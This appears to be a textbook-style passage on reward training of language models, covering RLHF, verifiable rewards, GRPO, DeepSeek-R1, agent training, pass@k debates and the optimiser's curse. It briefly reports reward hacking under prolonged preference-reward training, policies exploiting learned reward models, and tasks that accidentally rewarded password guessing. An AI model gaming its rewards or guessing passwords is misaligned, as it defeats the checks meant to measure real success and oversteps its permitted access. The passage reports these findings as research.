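The formula also describes an ideal that training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the base model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some observations. In one set of experiments, for example, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the base model, so doubling the improvement required about four times the divergence.

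### Reward from human preferences

Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness or good prose, so developers learn such rewards from people's choices. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and typically has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of good answers, using the same log loss as in pretraining.
2. Have the model write several answers to each of many prompts, and ask people which they prefer.
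3. Train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score.
4. Train the policy to earn higher scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model that step 1 produced.

The usual formula in step 3 converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the first leads by one point, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the log loss on people's choices. RLHF therefore uses two predictive models, the language model and the reward model, which predicts human judgement.

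Suppose that three out of four people prefer answer A to answer B, and that the base model writes both equally often. Under this formula, a well-fitted reward model scores A higher than B by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. At β = 1, the optimal policy then writes A three times as often as B, which matches people's preferences. At β = 0.5, it writes A nine times as often, so the smaller penalty turns a moderate majority preference into a nearly uniform style.

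Annotators' choices are also noisy. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another in 68% and 72% of comparisons. Most RLHF studies at the time recruited annotators in the United States, or in both the United States and Southeast Asia. Other populations might have chosen differently.

AI judges now do part of this work. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judges can favour whichever comes first. The researchers kept the pairs with a clear average preference and made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. This left 66,000 pairs for training a reward model of helpfulness. They trained a separate reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

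DeepSeek-V4 has no separate network for scoring answers. When a task's answers are hard to check, the model being trained evaluates them itself, reasoning in text and following a written list of criteria. Reward training improves its judging as well as its answering. DeepSeek says this requires only a small, diverse set of human annotations. Other developers still rely on people to some extent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers and test the models for safety.

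### Verifiable rewards

Some tasks can be checked automatically. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final answer with a known one, and in programming it can run the model's code against tests. These verifiable rewards do not depend on a learned reward model's score, which a policy can learn to exploit if training continues long enough. For this reason, Guo and colleagues avoided reward models on reasoning tasks.

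Their reasoning data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming competition problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A correct mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 and an incorrect one earned 0. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because they could not reliably check them at the time.

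The competition websites that supplied many of the programming problems do not publish their test cases, so the researchers had another model write programs that generate candidate tests for checking solutions. They threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that exposed the errors in known incorrect solutions. The accuracy of the reward depended on this selection, since a wrong program that passed every test still counted as correct.

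The reward for a mathematical answer also does not depend on how the model reached it. On a science question with four options, a blind guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time. Sound reasoning earns more reward on average, so training can still favour it, but no individual reward shows that the reasoning was sound.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Guo and colleagues used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method. The model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of those answers serves as the baseline, whereas REINFORCE usually learns its baseline.

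For DeepSeek-R1, each group had 16 answers. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

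The last case shows how much the method depends on pretraining. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 15% chance of solving it at least once in a group of 16. If it succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, the chance falls to 0.16%, and nearly all the computation for that problem is wasted.

The policy then changes to increase the average, over the group, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

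Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, and the clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. For a good answer, the first term stops growing once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, which helps keep any one batch from changing the policy too much. In one stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, ε was 10, so the limit applied only when ρ exceeded 11. Guo and colleagues explain that a low limit discards the training signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

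The penalty was very weak, with β at 0.001. The researchers also replaced the reference policy π_ref with the latest policy every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, two rounds would multiply an answer's base probability by exp(r/β) twice, which is equivalent to halving β. In the example with three answers, the wrong one would fall from 24% to 4%. The first DeepSeek-R1 model trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 such rounds.

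PPO, the main alternative to GRPO, trains a value network to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This network is usually about as large as the policy, and the prediction is difficult because a model that reasons at length may later revise or contradict what it first wrote. PPO also usually applies the KL penalty at every token, which can discourage long answers. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics problems with a smaller model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with one setting at its default value, but almost as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantages are that it needs less computation and is more convenient.

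### DeepSeek-R1

Guo and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from the pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base and learned from verifiable rewards alone, without examples of how to reason. At each training step, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and it generated about 5.3 million answers over the whole run.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. Both scores are well above the average human competitor's. The model also began to reason at much greater length, using hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. The researchers did not directly reward any of these changes, but answers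 with such steps were more often correct.

The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% shows how much reward training can achieve with a suitable base model, but the reasoning did not come from reward alone. DeepSeek-V3-Base had already been trained on many worked solutions, and its pretraining data included ordinary web pages containing a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models.

Korbak and colleagues attributed the success of KL-penalised training to keeping the trained model close to the base model, not to reward maximisation. That explanation fits DeepSeek-R1-Zero poorly, because its penalty was so weak and its reference model was updated during training. However, the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and a stronger penalty should limit this kind of drift from natural text.

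To make a more usable model, the researchers alternated between imitation and reward. They started again from the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rewritten to be more readable. They then trained it with reward on reasoning tasks, adding a reward for keeping to one language. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) counts about 800,000 examples in the second round of fine-tuning, which included writing and other general tasks. The final stage combined verifiable rewards with the reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table shows scores in per cent.

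| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IFEval) | Preferred answers (ArenaHard) | Code editing (Aider) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 53.6 | 12.2 |
| After first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 6.7 |
| After first reward stage | 74.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 25.6 |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 44.8 |
| Final DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 53.3 |

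Imitating a few thousand solutions was enough for the model to score 59.0% on the AIME, but those solutions came from a different model, which had been trained with reward. The first reward stage then added 15 points in mathematics and hardly changed how well the model followed instructions. The second fine-tuning contributed most to code editing, and the final reward stage contributed most to ArenaHard, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement for human readers, because the helpfulness reward model was trained on AI judgements that used ArenaHard's prompt format.

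The final stage ran for 1,700 steps and used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues found that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. They consider scaling up the method an open problem for tasks without a reliable check.

### Training agents on long tasks

DeepSeek-R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and it had little reward training in software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate. Developers have since extended reward training to both tool use and software engineering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an early example, was an agent that averaged 23 reasoning steps and explored more than 200 web addresses per task. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, almost entirely through reinforcement learning.

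In this kind of training, the model reads a task, then issues commands and reads their results until it stops. The reward then comes from checking the outcome, for example by running tests on a repaired program. The update changes the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Like any policy gradient, it doesn't require probabilities for what the environment does, so the model can learn to use a search engine or a compiler without anyone modelling how that tool behaves.

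*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a coding model, lists the main difficulties. Rewards are sparse. If a task takes 100 steps and the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task in 0.6% of attempts, and a group of 16 attempts has a 9% chance of containing a success. Credit assignment is coarse because one reward covers a whole attempt. If one disastrous command ruins an attempt with 99 sensible ones, a method that assigns a single advantage to the whole attempt makes all 100 commands less likely. Feedback from the environment can be unstable, and an agent can become too dependent on the particular software that connects it to its tools.

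Demonstrations help with sparse rewards by making the first successes more likely. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an earlier Moonshot model that was trained on large amounts of synthetic data for agents and with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. Other methods target credit assignment. AgentFlow, described in *MLExpert* (2026), uses the outcome of a whole attempt to train the decisions made during it.

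Agents that change files also need separate computers. Sixteen attempts at repairing the same program require sixteen copies of it, or one attempt could interfere with another. Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model in isolated virtual machines called sandboxes, and codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts their number at 51 million. The company has released the software that runs them (Open Source For You, *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions attempts of up to a million tokens and a system that saves the state of each attempt and its sandbox.

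A long project may produce more text than fits in even a million tokens of context. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trains agents to keep notes in ordinary files, which they can reread after the original text has left their working context. The tasks include shopping, coding and research. The reward depends only on how well the agent does the task, so the agent has to discover which notes help. Training is asynchronous, so the policy can be updated without waiting for the slowest attempt to finish.

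*Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced a system in which the model splits a complex task into parts and assigns them to several agents that work at the same time. The model was also trained with reinforcement learning on text and images together.

### Combining specialists

Training one model on every kind of task at once can improve some abilities at the expense of others. DeepSeek-V4 therefore began as a set of specialists in different domains, each fine-tuned separately and then trained using GRPO with rewards suited to its domain. DeepSeek also trained versions with different length penalties, which allowed the final model to offer both quick answers and long reasoning.

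A single student model then learned from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and a specialist gives its probabilities for each token in that answer. Training usually lowers the divergence KL(student ‖ specialist). In DeepSeek-V4, on-policy distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage that had produced the previous model. KAT-Coder-V2.5 combined its specialists in coding, tool use and other areas in a similar way.

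Distillation is closely related to the KL-penalised objective. Maximising that objective is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), where π* is the optimal policy. An optimal specialist would be π*, so a student that matched it would have the same policy. The student also gets more information per attempt, because a 10,000-token answer may receive only one reward, whereas the specialist provides a comparison at every token. Reward still determines what the specialists learn, but the final model learns much of it by matching their probabilities.

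### What developers do not disclose

Companies that publish their models' parameters give the fullest accounts of training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 discloses less. It describes pretraining on public, private and synthetic data, then further training to make the models behave according to a published set of values. Its review of the training data shows that reinforcement learning covered mathematics, long coding tasks, the use of graphical computer programs, and honest and harmless behaviour. Some of the computer tasks accidentally rewarded guessing passwords, and Anthropic removed those tasks from later training.

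The card's description of the training process omits the algorithm, the strength of any KL penalty, the mix of tasks and the amount of computing used for training with reward. For the preceding models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of such a model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from training with reward.

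Kimi K3 provides indirect evidence that the published methods are close to the state of the art. According to codepointer, it scored 57.1 on a broad index of capabilities from the firm Artificial Analysis soon after its release, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The similar scores make it less likely that the leading closed models of that time depended on a fundamentally different method, though they do not prove that the models were trained in similar ways.

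## What reward training adds to a pretrained model

Some companies release their models' parameters, so researchers can test the same network before and after reward training. They agree that reward training makes a model's first answer right more often, but disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that the pretrained one could not.

### Counting repeated attempts

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

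pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). Pass@1 averaged over a benchmark is ordinary accuracy. For large k, average pass@k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all, which researchers call its coverage.

Reward training can raise accuracy while lowering coverage. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the pretrained model solves one in 20% of attempts and the other in 2%. If reward training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, accuracy rises from 11% to 45%, but pass@256, the expected share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, falls from over 99% to 50%.

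### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with versions that other researchers had trained using GRPO and a reward for correct answers. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained versions did better at k = 1, but the pretrained models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter pretrained model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts. Tests of programming and visual reasoning gave similar results. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling.

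With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had given at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. Luck is an even less likely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass every test.

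Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training concentrates probability on reasoning that the pretrained model could already produce, an effect known as sharpening. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions had better coverage than its base model. This shows that imitation can pass abilities from one model to another, but not whether reward helped create them, because DeepSeek-R1 is a much larger model that was itself trained with reward.

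### Wider coverage

Liu and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025), after training with reward for about 2,000 steps, unusually long at the time. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), coverage kept growing on some difficult coding tasks and on some tasks unlike the training data, but reached a plateau on others. Training length alone can't explain why Yue and colleagues got different results, because their model's coverage shrank as training went on.

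Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both effects in the same models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. In most cases, especially in mathematics, accuracy rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved, both measures rose.

They also compared the strategies the Qwen model used before and after training, sampling 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, the base model always compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Such strategies may have been rare before training rather than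 absent. If the base model used a strategy in 1% of its answers, a sample of 16 would miss it 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues also prove that changing the probabilities of a fixed set of strategies can widen or narrow coverage, so wider coverage does not imply that the model has learned a new strategy.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the usual decline in coverage. Training typically samples about eight answers per problem. If one is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 answers is right, within about 10^−15 of certainty. More training on that problem can't noticeably improve coverage, but it still makes the model's answers less varied. When the researchers extended the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 5 to 20 passes through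 the data, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The training made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers, including correct ones. GRPO provides no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so the method has to penalise wrong answers directly. Chen and colleagues developed the idea into Bayesian Boundary Gating, which weights each problem by how much further training is likely to add to coverage. It was somewhat less accurate than the best standard method on each benchmark.

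Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the sharpening effect to fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at intermediate points. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. It also raised pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, reinforcement learning still raised accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32.

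Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the reward-trained mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested started directly from pretrained ones. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and a base model may need more to catch up. Some of their earliest runs failed to improve, and they left those runs out of the figures.

### Using tools and combining skills

Agents that use tools might gain more from reward training, because they can use the result of one action to choose the next. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that answers questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some questions require two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then finding the director's nationality. Before reward training, the agent solved 77 of 100 such questions at least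 once in 64 attempts. After reward training on 200 questions, it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. When it was instead trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions, it solved 73.

The gain is small. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains 11% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to sequential searching, but the agent also gained five questions and lost one when the two searches were independent. Across both kinds of question, it gained ten and lost two. A result at least that good would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that reward widened coverage for tool use, but little that sequential searching was the reason.

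Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, controlled which skills a model had before reward training. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and ignores any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Three small models learned each operation almost perfectly on its own, but their training examples never combined the two. None solved any of 150 combined test problems, with 64 attempts per problem.

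Reinforcement learning left two Qwen models at zero accuracy because no attempt ever earned a reward. Gemma 3 1B reached an average accuracy of 48% over three runs. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning, and those rare successes were enough for learning to start. After fine-tuning on 100 examples of combined operations, all three models improved substantially with reward. Yuan and colleagues had found in 2025 that reward could teach a model to combine two functions it knew only separately, and that the skill carried over to new settings.

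The table shows percentage scores before and after reward training for some of these experiments. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a ten-point change corresponds to three problems.

| Study | Model and method | Test | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, GRPO | BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 (k = 1,024) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 10.8 | 53.3 → 46.7 (k = 256) |
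| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Bayesian Boundary Gating | AIME 2025 | 7.4 → 9.9 | 53.3 → 63.3 (k = 256) |
| Qu | Qwen3-1.7B after 100 examples, GRPO | Combined operations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 (k = 64) |

### From one in a million to one in two

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. In theory, the pretrained model can already write any solution, and reward training only changes how likely it is to do so. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would form a correct solution given enough attempts, so they limit k, the number of attempts, to practical values.

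Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two. Mathematically, this is sharpening. But the pretrained model would have only a 0.1% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts, so researchers running a pass@k study would almost certainly count this as a new ability.

In long tasks, modest improvements at each step can produce such a jump. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time completes the task about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 96.6% of the time completes it half the time. With 100 steps, a model that is right half the time at each step succeeds about once in 10^30 attempts, and one that is right 99.3% of the time succeeds in about half. No feasible amount of sampling would produce a success from the weaker model on the 100-step task, even though it can perform every step. *New Skills or Sharper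 Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reward training builds reasoning paths the base model lacked by improving its performance on sub-tasks it could already solve.

Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one. A programmer can run 256 candidate programs and keep one that passes the tests, but a person with 256 answers to a medical question has no such test. Some mistakes also can't be undone, as when an agent sends the wrong email. In cases like these, a higher chance of success on the first attempt can be worth some loss of coverage.

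Reward training needs successes to learn from, as Qu's experiment showed. If all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers had been attempts at a single problem that the model solves once in a million tries, about five would have been right. Qu therefore argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates cases where training amplifies rare but reachable behaviour from cases where search, interaction or new information changes what the model generates. It counts the second kind as creating an ability, but credits the whole system and not the reward signal alone.

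### Returns to more computing

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with the computing spent on reward training. They describe the growth with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R(C) is the average success rate on held-out problems after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling R(C) approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model reaches 80% of the gain at four times C_mid and 90% at nine times.

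The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve's ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise 32-bit numbers in the network's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas changing how the method normalises advantages mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

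Each ceiling applies to one pretrained model and one set of training problems, so it doesn't limit the approach in general. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that a larger model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The predictions are also less reliable outside the training subject. Cheng and colleagues fitted similar curves, then nearly doubled the compute and found that the curves still predicted mathematics scores well but were less accurate for coding and planning.

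Khatri and colleagues put the reward training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the computing used for pretraining. Because this share was so small, developers could increase it quickly. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that such rapid increases will soon become impractical. Using benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that reward training typically needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is run. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on scaling reward training are thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

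### Separating the two contributions

Experiments in chess most clearly separate what pretraining and reward training each contribute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then fine-tuned the networks to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them on chess puzzles with a reward given only when every move in the solution was right.

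Networks with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reward training, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. For a 20-million-parameter network, the best share of compute for reward training grew from 5% to 32% as total compute increased. When compute was limited, it was better to use most of it for pretraining, because starting reward training early did not make up for a weak initial policy.

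In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, reward training consistently raised pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt. For the larger networks, it hardly changed pass@16, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, and spending the same computing on pretraining often improved that score more. In this experiment, pretraining therefore did more to widen the range of solutions the network could produce, while reward training did more to make a correct one likely on any given attempt.

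On easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the network already favoured. On harder ones, it also raised correct moves with an initial probability below 5% into the network's top three, but it strengthened some wrong moves too. Shen and colleagues found the same dependence on pretraining in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained for mathematics, though they did not measure pass@k in that model.

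### How much an attempt can teach

Another difference between the two kinds of training is how much information they provide. A pass/fail reward answers one yes-or-no question about a whole attempt, so it carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail reward provides, on average, 1 bit of information per attempt when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, and 0.00002 bits when it succeeds one time in a million. In pretraining, every token provides a signal, so a document of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 signals. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1/8, seeing that token provides 3 bits.

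An article from the Dwarkesh Podcast points out that reward training is at a disadvantage because each attempt takes a lot of computing and yields little information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord estimates that tasks at the limit of current models' abilities take more than a million tokens. A pass/fail reward then provides less than one bit per million tokens. He estimates that this is roughly a millionth of the information that pretraining provides for the same computing.

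John Schulman, a co-inventor of PPO, used the same reasoning to explain why reward training can work with very small changes to a network. LoRA keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small adapter alongside them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the smallest adapter has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports that such adapters matched full training when models learned mathematics from reward. For the same reason, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends smaller adapters for reinforcement learning.

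But some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining concerns wording, names and other details irrelevant to a particular task, whereas a reward depends directly on success at it. The correctness rewards for all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. So little information could plausibly raise its AIME score by 62 points only if the pretrained model already had most of the knowledge it needed.

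Denser feedback can remove the one-bit limit. If a grader reports the results of 20 software tests separately, each attempt can provide up to 20 bits. Rewards after each step and on-policy distillation both provide more information as the task gets longer. A single demonstration of a solution that a model would find once in a million attempts also provides about 20 bits, roughly as much as the pass/fail results of a million attempts of its own. This helps explain why 100 examples made such a difference in Qu's experiment.

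But someone has to supply the demonstration or the scores for individual steps, and those scores can be wrong. If nobody has solved the problem, there is no demonstration to copy.

### Mathematics in 2026

Systems that combine pretraining with reward training can nevertheless solve some open problems. OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. No proof existed when the pretraining data was collected, so the models did more than recall a known solution.

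Benchmark results rose just as steeply. When Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark, was launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4.

These results reflect pretraining, reward training and any search or tools the systems used, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. For a long proof, a pass@k comparison wouldn't show this either. If the pretrained model had a 90% chance of getting each of 500 steps right, it would complete the proof about once in 10²³ attempts, too rarely for anyone to observe.

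## How optimisation exploits errors in a learned model

A model can have a low average error on its data and still lead an optimiser to choose a poor action. The optimiser looks for the action with the highest predicted return, and sometimes an action ranks first only because the model overestimates its return.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 1.5. With three options it averages 0.85, and with 1,000 it averages 3.2. A planner that compares 1,000 worthless plans will therefore greatly overestimate the value of the one it picks.

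*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. That error averages zero, so the chosen option's overestimate averages at least zero.

The curse can also lead to worse choices. Suppose the parcel robot has the correct value for the long route, 7.2 points, and its model estimates the values of ten untried shortcuts. Each shortcut is really worth 6 points, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 7.5, and in 71% of cases it exceeds 7.2, so the robot chooses a shortcut over the better long route. With 100 shortcuts this would happen almost every time, so a wider search makes the result worse.

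The effect is smaller when the options differ in value, because the choice then depends more on their value and less on errors in the estimates. It is also smaller when the options share the same errors. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chosen option is overestimated by half a point on average. If both estimates always have the same error, the average overestimate is zero. Overrating every plan by the same amount also leaves a world model's ranking of them unchanged.

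Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule. If the robot's designer expects shortcuts to be worth 6 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the adjusted estimate is

6 + (estimate − 6) × 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²)

which turns 7.5 into 6.3. The robot stays on the long route unless a shortcut's raw estimate exceeds 12. The difficulty, as Ben-Haim points out, is knowing where to get the prior.

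### How errors compound

A planner usually scores a whole sequence of predicted events, called a rollout, in which each prediction is the input for the next. If each step has a 1% chance of an error, a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no errors. The chance is 95% for 5 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Some errors fade. For example, an error about where a ball starts in a bowl stops mattering once the ball settles at the bottom. Other errors grow, because a wrong prediction leads to a situation that the model predicts less accurately.

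In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) recorded 450 steps of a simulated one-legged robot hopping, then ran the same actions through a learned model 1,000 times. The predictions drifted further and further apart, and their average gradually lost the regular hopping motion.

They also derived a limit on how far the predicted return can differ from the real one. If the policy is the one that collected the data, the limit is

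2γ r_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest reward and ε is the model's error at each step, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and true probability of any event. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the limit is 198. The largest possible return is only 100, so a model with a 1% error at each step comes with no useful guarantee over this horizon.

### Leaving the data behind

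Distribution shift occurs when an agent meets situations that differ from those in its training data, as happens when an improved policy takes it to different places. Janner and colleagues found that a model's error rises as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data, but rises more slowly when the model has more data. Later work by He and colleagues found that error also rises this way in MuZero.

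As an optimiser moves away from the data, it searches for the actions that the model rates most highly. Suppose all the parcel robot's recorded trips were at speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and its model has correctly learned that doubling the speed halves the travel time. The robot never tipped over in a bend on those trips, so the model predicts an excellent result at 5 metres per second, and the optimiser chooses that speed. Testing the model on more trips in the recorded speed range would not reveal the problem.

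If the robot learns while acting, it tips over once and the model can then learn from that example. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, so it can't collect new data to correct the model. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier proof by Ross and Bagnell that planning with a model learned this way, without safeguards, can produce arbitrarily bad policies.

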